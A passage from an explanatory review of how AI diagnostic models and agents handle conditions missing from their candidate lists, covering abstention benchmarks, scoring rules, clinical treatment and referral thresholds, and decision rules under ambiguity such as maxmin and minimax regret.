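More encouragingly, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that giving medical language models an explicit option to abstain consistently led to safer abstention, whereas larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. The two findings are compatible, because an abstain option can make a model abstain more often, but Du and colleagues' results show that it may still abstain on the wrong questions.

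### Eighteen rheumatology cases

Madrid-García and colleagues ran a smaller but more realistic test with 70 case descriptions, most of them published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. Each came with between 5 and 18 possible diagnoses that AI systems had proposed in an earlier study. In 18 cases, the right diagnosis was missing from the list because no system had proposed it, not because anyone had removed it for the experiment.

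The researchers tested nine conditions, meaning models or settings of a model, such as GPT-6 Sol with and without reasoning. They first made each model choose from the list as it stood, then added "none of the above" to every case. That option was correct in 18 cases and wrong in 52, which provides the comparison that the replacement test lacks.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" when it was correct (18 cases) | Chose it when it was wrong (52 cases) | Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.90 before the option was available (18 cases) |
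|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Laya | 9 | 32 | 7 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clef | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Laya chose "none of the above" most often, but it did so in 62% of cases where the right diagnosis was on the list and only 50% of cases where it wasn't. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that the researchers used as a decision model, did best. It never rejected a list that contained the right diagnosis, but it also failed to reject 14 of the 18 lists that didn't contain it.

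GPT-6 Sol never chose "none of the above" in the 18 cases where that was correct, although it was the most accurate model on the other 52, getting 40 right. Unlike the models in Du and colleagues' tests, it had time to reason, so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain these errors.

Six of the nine conditions gave at least one wrong answer a probability of 0.90 or more when the right diagnosis was missing. A clinic that automatically accepted answers at that level would have accepted those errors. But high confidence was less common in these cases. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning never rejected an incomplete list, but it reached 0.90 in only one of the 18 cases with incomplete lists (6%), compared with 23 of the 52 with complete lists (44%). Its confidence may have been lower simply because these cases were harder, since earlier systems had failed to suggest the missing diagnoses.

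Four out of 18 is 22%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. A model that never chose "none of the above" in 18 cases might still choose it up to about 15% of the time. Most of the case reports were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Neither this study nor Du and colleagues' tested doctors on the same questions, so it is hard to know how much better a person would do.

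### Older tests and different wording

The problem predates decision models. Griot and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models gave confident answers to medical questions even when no correct option was available. Accuracy also fell in a replacement test that Bedi and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* the same year.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models 175 questions that should be impossible to answer without a medical image, and withheld the image. When they replaced one of the wrong options with "Unknown", the models' accuracy rose by five to eight percentage points. "Unknown" was arguably the best answer, but the models seem to have treated it as an easy option to rule out. Ruling out one of five options would raise a random guesser's accuracy by about as much, from 20% to 25%.

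The wording of the abstention option also matters. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions with no correct answer listed. The abstention option stated that no answer was correct, admitted not knowing, or asked for help. All three avoid a wrong diagnosis, but most models chose the request for help less often than the statement that no answer was correct, and the difference was largest in the most advanced models. When the only choices were one wrong diagnosis and a request for help, the models asked for help 36% of the time on average, less than the 50% expected from random choice. Reasoning step by step increased abstention but didn't remove the effect of the wording.

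This complicates the design of clinical systems. The answers "none of these diagnoses fits" and "ask a specialist" can lead to the same referral, yet a model may choose one and not the other for the same patient.

### Diagnosis without a list

One alternative is to drop the list and let the model name any disease. The right diagnosis is then never excluded, but the model has to generate it itself.

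*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases, with the evidence spread over several turns of a conversation. Average accuracy was 76.9% with a list of options and 57.0% without one. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions and found a larger drop, from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models designed for medicine had the largest drops in accuracy.

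Models might do better when given answer options because they have memorised the exam. To check this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they were also accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of their success with options.

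A likelier explanation is that the options themselves help, because recognising a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues gave three models a wrong diagnosis as advice. The models' accuracy was 8 to 56 percentage points higher when the advice also mentioned the right diagnosis and recommended neither. An exam gives similar help when its options include the right answer.

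Part of the drop may come from the marking. Without the options, some exam questions have several reasonable answers, and Fang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the official one. But their automatic marker may also have accepted too many answers. Two doctors reviewed a sample of the answers it had accepted and confirmed only 69% as matches.

Models don't readily abstain when the list is removed, either. Fang and colleagues let models abstain both before and after receiving advice. When given a wrong diagnosis attributed to experienced clinicians, GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses, replacing 116 with wrong ones and abstaining on only 43. Of the 116 wrong diagnoses, 88% matched the one attributed to the clinicians.

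These free-text experiments mostly used small or older models, and the most capable models may well do better. But the results show that a high score on multiple-choice questions is poor evidence that a system will produce a diagnosis it wasn't given as an option.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Most exams give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise the score. When Gu and colleagues withheld the images, GPT-4o often refused to answer and scored 3.4%, while GPT-5 scored 37.7%. Refusing was a sensible response to a missing image, but the scoring made GPT-4o look much worse than GPT-5.

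A different scoring rule can make abstention worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues proposed choosing a confidence level t and telling the model about it in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

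This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence.

| Confidence level t | Cost of a wrong answer | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
| 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | Above 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | Above 90% |

An ordinary exam corresponds to the first row. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual knowledge in more than 40 subjects, corresponds to the second, because its main index penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one and doesn't penalise abstention. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, though it measures general knowledge rather than diagnosis.

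If developers train and select models using tests that reward guessing, scoring probably explains part of why models tend not to abstain. It explains the replacement results less directly, because "none of the above" earned a full point there, and a model could not raise its score by choosing a wrong diagnosis instead. Models may pick a named answer because they were trained on questions where one of the named answers was nearly always right.

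The same rule can be applied to the invented patient, using the values of treatment and referral. If we ignore B, treating for A is worth 20 points more than referral if the patient has A and 50 points less if the patient has U. A wrong answer therefore loses 2.5 times as many points as a right one gains. This makes t about 0.71, so the system should treat for A only if its probability for A is above 71%.

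But that probability has to account for U, and the system's 0.9 for A doesn't. A penalty for wrong answers can train a system to abstain when its confidence is low, but a system that gives A a high probability for the wrong reason will still treat for A.

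## When should a system treat, test or refer if the condition may be unknown?

Suppose for now that the system has a value for u, the probability that the patient has an unknown condition, perhaps from a clinic's records or a specialist's guess. The system can then choose between treating, testing and referring by expected utility, as it did between the treatments for A and B. Doctors have had a simple version of this calculation, for one disease at a time, since the 1970s.

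### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before treating it is better than leaving it alone. The answer depends on two differences in utility:

- benefit = the utility of treating a patient who has the disease − the utility of not treating them
- harm = the utility of not treating a patient who doesn't have the disease − the utility of treating them

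If p is the probability of the disease, treatment gains p × benefit on average and loses (1 − p) × harm. The gain is larger than the loss when:

p > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If the benefit is 30 points and the harm is 10, the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A doctor who follows the rule will treat many patients who probably don't have the disease. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a fever, shortness of breath and an unclear chest X-ray. Pneumonia is far from certain, but antibiotics are probably still appropriate.

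A test adds a third option, as Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Suppose a test for the same disease is positive in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, and its discomfort and risk take away 1 point. Treating only patients who test positive gains an average of 0.9 × 30 points for a patient with the disease and loses an average of 0.1 × 10 for one without it. Subtracting the 1 point for the test gives an overall average of 28p − 2, compared with 40p − 10 for treating without a test and zero for doing nothing.

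| Probability of the disease | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 7% | Neither test nor treat |
| 7% to 67% | Test, and treat if positive |
| Above 67% | Treat without testing |

A test is only worth doing if its result could change what the doctor does next. AHRQ describes an 80-year-old man who asks for a blood test because he is worried about heart failure. His chance of having it is about 2%, and an abnormal result would raise that to only about 8%, so his doctor might advise against the test. In an example from a National Academies Press text, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would treat the patient either way, so they wouldn't order the test.

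Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that doctors haven't used the model much because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they act on. They suggest several reasons, including that patients may weigh benefits and harms differently. The model also puts everyone without the disease in one group, whether they are healthy or have some other, possibly dangerous, disease. Treating a patient for the wrong disease may delay the treatment they need, so the harm depends on what else the patient might have.

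### Adding the unknown condition

The invented patient's table has a separate column for U, which makes this harm explicit. A and B now share a probability of 1 − u, still in the ratio of nine to one. The expected utilities are:

- Treat for A: (1 − u) × 85 + u × 10 = 85 − 75u
- Refer: (1 − u) × 70 + u × 60 = 70 − 10u

Treating for B is worth 45 − 35u, which is always less than referring. Treating for A and referring are worth the same when 65u = 15, so the system should treat for A if u is below about 0.23 and refer if it is above.

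This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule again, with referral in place of doing nothing. Treating for A is worth 15 points more than referral if the patient's condition is on the list, and 50 points less if it isn't. The system should therefore treat if the probability that the condition is listed exceeds 50 ÷ (50 + 15), or about 77%.

More generally, let r be the value of referral for a patient with an unknown condition, and v the value of treating that patient for A. The choice changes at:

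u = 15 ÷ (15 + r − v)

| Value of treating for A under U (v) | Value of referral under U (r) | Refer if u is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.23 |
| −1,000 | 60 | 0.014 |

If the treatment for A were fairly harmless, with a v of 50, the system could treat for A even if it thought the patient probably had something else. If the treatment could be disastrous in the wrong patient, a 2% chance of an unknown condition would justify referral. If v were at least as high as r, treatment would be better at any value of u.

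So a system that has to act on an uncertain diagnosis needs to know how each action turns out when the diagnosis is wrong. This may be easier to estimate than u. A doctor who hasn't identified a patient's disease still knows that a few days of a mild painkiller will rarely do much damage, and that drugs that suppress the immune system are dangerous if the real cause is an infection. A clinic could also look up what happened to past patients it treated for A who turned out to have something else. Those records would leave out undiscovered mistakes, but they would give the system a value of v based on real patients.

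### Which test is worth doing?

The value of information is how much a test raises the expected utility of the best plan. If u is 0.2, the probability of A is 0.72 and that of B is 0.08. Without a test, treating for A has an expected utility of 70 points and referral has 68, so the system treats for A. The three tests compared below are free and always accurate about what they measure.

One test shows whether the patient's condition is on the list. If it is, the system treats for A, and if it isn't, the system refers the patient. The expected value of this policy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80.

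Another test separates A from B but gives no information about U. A patient with an unknown condition gets the result "A" nine times in ten and "B" otherwise, the same rates as for patients with listed conditions overall, so u stays at 0.2. The system treats whichever condition the result indicates, for an expected value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74.

The last test is positive for A and negative for everything else. After a negative result, the patient has either B or U, and U is more likely. The system treats for A after a positive result and refers the patient after a negative one. The expected value of this policy is 0.72 × 90 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.2 × 60, or 82.4.

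| Test | True gain | Gain calculated by a system that omits U |
|---|---|---|
| Listed or unlisted | 10 | 0 |
| A or B, uninformative about U | 4 | 5 |
| A or anything else | 12.4 | 5 |

A system that omits U assigns probability 1 to the condition being listed. It predicts that the listed-or-unlisted test will always confirm this, so the test can't change its choice and it assigns the test no value. It also can't distinguish the other two tests, since they would give identical results if A and B were the only possibilities. Even if it happens to order the test for A, it will take a negative result as proof of B and treat for B, and the test used this way is worth only 74.

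Real tests make mistakes. The anomaly detector described earlier catches 80% of unlisted conditions and raises false alarms for 5% of other patients. It would add 7.4 points if u were 20%. If u were 1%, it would add nothing, because the system would treat for A even after an alarm. The detector can change the choice only if u is between about 2% and 59% before the test. If using it takes away 1 point, it is worthwhile only if u is between 4% and 55%. These limits are Pauker and Kassirer's two testing thresholds, applied to the unknown condition.

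The calculations assume that the system knows how likely each test result is in patients with an unknown condition, which is hard to know for the same reason that a likelihood for U is hard to find. The problem is less serious when a test detects a feature that few other diseases share. If A is an infection, a laboratory culture that grows its bacterium is good evidence for A, because most unlisted diseases won't produce that result. A feature that is only more common in A than in B, such as a high fever, may also be common in unlisted diseases.

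### What doctors do when no diagnosis fits

Doctors often have to act without a diagnosis. Scott, Doust and colleagues (2023), in *Coping with uncertainty in clinical practice*, cite a study of 592 patients who came to an American emergency department with acute breathlessness. Almost a third remained undiagnosed after a full standard work-up. In a British study of 50 new patients with a diagnostic problem, fewer than half had a certain diagnosis by the end of the first consultation. Most of these patients probably had a condition already described in textbooks.

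A doctor in this position has several options besides guessing:

- Supportive care, such as oxygen, fluids or pain relief, depends more on the patient's state than on the cause.
- Broad treatment covers several possible causes at once, as some antibiotics do.
- Watchful waiting gives the disease time to show itself. The doctor tells the patient which changes should bring them back.
- Referral passes the patient to someone who knows more diseases or has better tests.
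- Programmes for undiagnosed disease take patients whom specialists have already failed to diagnose.

Broad treatment can be better than either treating for A or referring. Suppose the clinic also had a drug worth 75 points to a patient with A or B and 50 to one with an unknown condition. Its expected utility would be 75 − 25u, which makes it the best choice when u is between 0.20 and 0.33. It helps a patient with A less than the drug for A would, and a patient with an unknown condition less than referral would, but a doctor who can't tell which condition a patient has may reasonably prefer it to both.

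Watchful waiting works like a test that costs time instead of money. It suits a patient who is likely to get better or to develop clearer symptoms, and it is dangerous for one who could deteriorate within hours. (A treatment can serve as a test too, if the doctor decides beforehand when to stop it.)

Results from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American medical centres, give some idea of what referral can achieve in the hardest cases. The network reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that it had diagnosed 132 of the 382 patients it had fully evaluated, or 35%. About a fifth of the diagnoses, covering roughly 7% of the patients evaluated, led to a recommended change in treatment. The network also defined 31 new syndromes, so some of its patients had conditions that no list of known conditions could have contained.

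A diagnosis can help even if it doesn't change the treatment, such as by ending a long series of tests. But with odds like these, a designer shouldn't assume that referral always has a high value for a patient with an unknown condition. If referral were worth 30 instead of 60 to the invented patient, the system should treat for A until u reached 0.43. Seeing a surgeon quickly was worth a great deal, however, to the eight patients in the Leeds trial who needed urgent surgery for conditions outside the program's list.

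Referral also has a downside for patients with a listed condition, who lose 15 points on average in the invented case. Scott and colleagues link clinicians' intolerance of uncertainty to overuse of tests, more unnecessary referrals and settling on a diagnosis too early. According to AHRQ, clinicians who believe that medicine involves little uncertainty also tend to test and treat too much.

### Choosing questions from a short list

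Many recent diagnostic agents are language models that question a patient, keep a short list of candidate diagnoses and choose each question to narrow the list. They usually aim to reduce entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the candidates. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability. A question's information gain is how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy.

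This way of choosing would work quite well for the invented patient if U were on the list. When u is 0.2, the test for A against anything else has an information gain of 0.86 bits, the listed-or-unlisted test 0.72 and the test between A and B 0.38, which ranks them in the same order as their gains in utility. If U is missing, the listed-or-unlisted test has an information gain of zero and the other two have 0.47 bits each. The bad choice of test here is due to the incomplete list, not the use of entropy.

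*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that partly allows for an incomplete list of diagnoses. At each turn, a language model names five candidate diagnoses and writes five possible questions. Four of them compare the leading candidate with each of the others. The fifth is exploratory, meant to uncover diseases that aren't among the five. The agent simulates a "yes" and a "no" to every question, scores the results and asks the question with the highest score.

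Half of the score is information gain, which can count against the exploratory question because an answer that cast doubt on all five candidates would tend to spread the probability out. The other half favours questions whose two possible answers lead to unrelated diseases, or that keep a range of diseases under consideration. The agent may never ask the exploratory question.

If a new disease enters the list, MedClarify gives it the average prior of the existing candidates. This stops the agent from ignoring a late suggestion, but it gives a very rare disease the same prior as a common one. The list has no entry for "none of these", and the agent always finishes with five named diagnoses. It stops after ten turns, or earlier if the leading candidate's probability passes 0.97 or its lead over the next one passes 0.85.

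Wong and colleagues tested the agent on 469 published cases with a simulated patient. In the hardest version, it started with only the patient's demographic details and main symptom. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average, it was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than a similar agent that asked questions without scoring them. With accuracy that low, an option to stop and refer would have been useful.

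Other agents start from a closed list of diagnoses. One set of prompts in *Value of Information* (2026) gives the model a fixed set of diseases and has it ask yes-or-no questions that each roughly halve the set. *MeDxAgent* (2026) has its model ask the question that best distinguishes the top three diagnoses. If the patient's real disease is missing from the list, even a perfect answer to such a question may not add it.

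Agents can also consider how serious a mistake would be. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* that a question may make an agent more confident that a patient has acid reflux without settling whether the patient could be having a heart attack. Their agent, CaRDI, estimates a clinical loss that combines the chance of a wrong main diagnosis with the severity of any plausible diseases it has dropped from consideration. It asks another question only if the expected fall in this loss is large enough to justify asking.

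On 490 test cases, CaRDI got the main diagnosis right about 96% of the time after fewer than four questions, while the most accurate rival agent got 87%. Choosing questions by clinical loss instead of entropy reduced the loss by 21.5% and cut the share of severe diseases omitted from 39% to 30%. Choosing by loss is also much closer to Pauker and Kassirer's approach. But CaRDI still divides all its probability among a fixed set of diseases, so a dangerous disease outside the set adds nothing to the estimated loss. Its safety margin is based on past cases and holds only if new patients resemble them.

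### Agents that can add a diagnosis or give up

The best-known agent of this kind, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, has an open list of diagnoses. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. A single language model plays five roles. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities, and another picks tests that distinguish between them. A third, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for errors.

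A challenger can help when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, because evidence against the leading diagnosis doesn't have to favour another listed one. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the version of the study published in *Science*, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

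MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36% for doctors who were allowed to look things up. However, every case had a known answer, so giving a diagnosis was always appropriate. The results therefore don't measure how often the agent would name a disease when it should have referred the patient.

Some designs allow for the possibility that the system's hypotheses are incomplete. *GraphDx* (2026) instructs the model to treat suggestions from its map of diseases and symptoms as hints, because the map may be incomplete. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) lets an agent add hypotheses after an informative answer. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), which deals with microscope slides, treats "none of the above" as a claim that every other listed finding is absent, which the agent can check.

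*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that eliminates hypotheses one by one and records the case as unresolved if none is left. The agent abstained on 35 of 1,034 cases. Every case had a reference diagnosis, so each abstention counted as an error. A test that included patients with unlisted diseases would show whether the agent abstains on the right cases.

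In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to flag medical notes with too little evidence to meet the criteria for a diagnosis. In one example, the model diagnosed acute liver failure but noted that the record didn't rule out earlier cirrhosis. Such a flag can prompt a useful test, but this depends on the right disease already being among those the model considers.

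### Handing over half the patients

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested an agent called Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency patients, each with one of 12 diseases. The agent runs on Jev, the decision model described earlier, which estimates the probability that a particular test "should be ordered now". The agent orders the test if this probability is at least 0.5, without calculating what the result would be worth.

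Decision2Care picks its final diagnosis from a standard catalogue of medical codes, which covers far more than the 12 diseases. It was right 86.5% of the time and took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient.

Bao and colleagues also asked Jev to divide its probability among the 12 diseases and "other" after each step. One patient had a severe headache, and Jev at first gave bleeding around the brain a probability of 0.79. After a normal head scan, Jev gave "other" the highest probability. The patient had meningitis, which was one of the 12, and a spinal fluid test later pointed to it. The rise in "other" was a reasonable sign that the search should continue, but the researchers took these readings separately, and they had no effect on which tests the agent ordered.

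The agent keeps a diagnosis if its confidence is at least 0.70 and otherwise refers the case to a clinician. In one run it kept 269 cases and got 265 of them right, or 98.5%. It referred the other 277, which included 67 of its 71 errors. About three quarters of the referred diagnoses were correct, so the clinicians would have had a lot of extra work.

Bao and colleagues set the cutoff so that the agent would keep about half the cases. Pauker and Kassirer's formula would give different cutoffs for different treatments, depending on how much each one helps if the diagnosis is right and harms if it is wrong. An operation would usually need a higher cutoff than a course of antibiotics.

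In one of the four cases that the agent misdiagnosed and did not refer to a clinician, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent settled on that diagnosis without ordering a test for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the enzyme result from the patient's record, the agent still chose the wrong disease, but its confidence fell to 0.62, which would have been low enough for a referral.

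## Which decision rules work without a probability for the unknown?

The calculations for treating, testing and referring all needed a value for u, the probability of an unknown condition, but often only a range can be defended. Suppose U has a prior of 0.05, and a specialist is sure only that the patient's results have a probability of at most 0.063 under U. Then u could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Attema and colleagues (2018) describe a series of clinical cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which several illnesses were usually possible and doctors never had objective probabilities.

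A system in this position can use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. Here the set contains every distribution that keeps A nine times as probable as B and gives U a probability u between 0 and 0.4. Treating for A is worth 85 − 75u and referral is worth 70 − 10u, so treatment is better when u is 0 and referral is better when u is 0.4.

| Action | Value if u is 0 | Value if u is 0.4 | Lowest value | Largest shortfall from the better action |
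|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 85 | 55 | 55 | 11 |
| Refer | 70 | 66 | 66 | 15 |

### The best worst case

The maxmin rule, which goes back to Abraham Wald, scores each action by its lowest expected utility:

maxmin value of an action = the minimum, over every distribution in the credal set, of its expected utility

Treating for A scores 55 and referral 66, so the system refers.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), showed which preferences lead to this rule. Under one of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options must find a random mixture of them at least as good as either, because mixing can hedge. With Ellsberg's urn, for example, tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow gives exactly a one-third chance of winning.

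Their other main axiom weakens a standard one. In ordinary expected utility theory, someone who prefers f to g must still prefer f after mixing both with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed value and so can't hedge either one. A gamble might hedge g but not f, which could reverse the preference.

The drawback of maxmin is that it can ignore a lot of evidence. Suppose further tests rule out B, so that the patient has either A or U. Treating for A is now worth 90 − 80u, which is 58 at worst, and the system still refers. Evidence for A over B can't change its choice unless the evidence also lowers the upper limit on u. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a related result for treatment choices in which even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty about which treatment is better.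 In its setting, a planner who uses maxmin keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

### The smallest regret

Leonard Savage proposed judging an action by how far it falls short of the best one available:

regret of an action at a given u = the highest expected utility available at that u − the expected utility of the action

The minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. If u is 0.4, treating for A is 11 points worse than referral. If u is 0, referral is 15 points worse than treating for A. The system therefore treats for A, whereas under maxmin it refers.

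Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends minimax regret because an action with a small maximum regret is close to the best one wherever the truth lies in the range. Treatment's worst value is 55, but the best action in that case is worth only 66, so the regret is 11. Maxmin counts all of a bad outcome against an action, including the part that no available choice could have prevented.

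With only two actions, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range for u with a threshold. The largest regret from treating is 65 times the upper limit on u, minus 15. The largest regret from referring is 15 minus 65 times the lower limit. Treating has the smaller maximum regret if the midpoint is below about 0.23, the same threshold as for a known u. The midpoint here is 0.2, so the system treats, as it would if u were known to be 0.2, although nobody has said that 0.2 is more likely than any other value.

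A third action can change the choice between the first two, even if the system doesn't take it. Suppose the clinic can also admit the patient to hospital for intensive investigation, which is worth 60 to a patient with A or B and 90 to a patient with U.

| Action | Regret if u is 0 | Regret if u is 0.4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Refer | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Admit | 25 | 0 | 25 |

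The system now refers the patient, although it would have treated them if admission had been impossible. Many theories of rational choice rule out such switches with an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats violations of this axiom as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. Maxmin satisfies the axiom, because an action's lowest value doesn't depend on which other actions are available.

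### A weight for pessimism

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951 for people with too little evidence to assign probabilities. They choose a weight w for the worst case and give the rest to the best case:

Hurwicz score = w × lowest value + (1 − w) × highest value

Treating for A scores 85 − 30w and referral scores 70 − 4w, so the system chooses referral when w is above 15/26, or about 0.58.

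Hurwicz also studied why anyone should look only at the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version of his argument, which uses four conditions:

- Preferences are transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
- It doesn't matter which state has which value.
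- Merging two states makes no difference if neither option distinguishes between them.

Together, these conditions make any two options with the same best and worst values equally good. Treating for A is worth 90, 40 and 10 to patients with A, B and U. A drug worth 90, 80 and 10 would be better for patients with B and just as good for the others, but under these conditions the two treatments are equally good. Adding a requirement to prefer the better drug makes the conditions inconsistent.

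The third condition is hard to accept for the invented patient, because it excludes the evidence that A is nine times as probable as B. Applying Hurwicz's formula to the range of expected utilities, as above, uses that evidence. The system then behaves as if u were 0.4w.

This version still doesn't use a best guess. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* describes an alternative that takes a weighted average of the worst case and the expected utility at the best guess. If the best guess for u is 0.1, the system refers once the weight on the worst case is above 0.44.

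### The choice of range

All these rules avoid a single value for u, but they need an upper limit on it. If the lower limit is 0, the system refers when the upper limit is above these values:

| Rule | Refer if the upper limit on u is above |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.23 |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Minimax regret | 0.46 |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.25 | 0.92 |

If a designer can't defend any upper limit on u below 1, every rule in the table leads to referral, even for a patient with textbook signs of A. But a limit may be easier to find than a probability. In the earlier example, u stayed below 0.1 when A and B explained the results well, and with that limit every rule leads to treatment. The rules recommend different actions for patients whose results fit the listed conditions badly.

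Dominance can't always settle such disagreements. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* studies treatment problems in which every rule, "no matter how exotic", is admissible. Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, accepts that a clinician may have several reasonable rules to choose from and no uniquely optimal one.

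### Treating some patients and referring others

A health agency has an option that a doctor with a single patient doesn't. It can treat some of a group of similar patients and refer the rest. Manski shows that an agency using minimax regret will always split the group if it doesn't know which action is better:

share to refer = largest gain from referring ÷ (largest gain from referring + largest gain from treating)

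For patients like the invented one, this is 11 ÷ (11 + 15), or 42%. The agency's average regret per patient is then at most about 6.3 points, compared with 11 if it treats everyone and 15 if it refers everyone. An agency using maxmin would refer them all.

Splitting also produces evidence. If the agency chooses at random whom to refer, specialists will examine a representative 42% of the patients, and their diagnoses could help narrow the range for u. In what Manski calls adaptive diversification, the agency revises the split for each new group of patients as the evidence accumulates.

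The obvious objection is that similar patients get different care. Manski replies that they all have the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but admits that they are treated unequally afterwards. Some patients may not find that equal chance comforting enough. The method also needs an organisation that controls care for many people, such as Britain's National Health Service.

Manski and a colleague have applied the idea to a new diagnostic test for tuberculosis, among other areas. In describing their work, the Center for Global Development distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from using samples, from "deep" uncertainty, which may come from missing data or from trials whose results don't carry over to other patients.

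Manski has also studied how to choose drug doses. Trials usually compare only a few doses, so doctors have no direct evidence about the others. If a higher dose never makes the drug less effective and never prevents a side effect, the trial results put bounds on the effects of an untested dose. In some of Manski's calculations, a clinician using minimax regret chooses a dose that no trial has tested. This problem involves ambiguity about the probabilities of the outcomes, but all the possible outcomes are known.

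### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less extreme rule in 2005. The decision maker gives each possible distribution a weight and applies a function φ to the expected utilities before averaging them:

smooth value = the sum, over every distribution, of (its weight × φ(expected utility under it))

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as utility rises, losses count for more than equal gains, so the decision maker dislikes actions whose expected utility varies a lot between distributions.

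Suppose u is either 0 or 0.4, with equal weights. Treating for A is worth 70 on average and referral 68. With φ(x) = −exp(−x ÷ 20), treating is as good as a guaranteed 65 and referral is as good as a guaranteed 68, so the system refers. As φ curves more sharply, the system's choices approach those of maxmin.

Formenti calls this the model closest in spirit to the original Bayesian one. It is also the least useful when nobody can give a probability for the unknown, because its weights already imply one, an average u of 0.2 in the example. The rule only adds a penalty for not knowing whether 0.2 is right.

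### Doubts about the diagnosis and the treatment

Health economists usually handle ambiguity with sensitivity analysis, recalculating the result with different probabilities. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, point out that this assumes people are neutral towards ambiguity. They found that aversion to ambiguity makes a doctor more inclined to treat if the diagnosis is in doubt, and less inclined if the effect of the treatment is in doubt.

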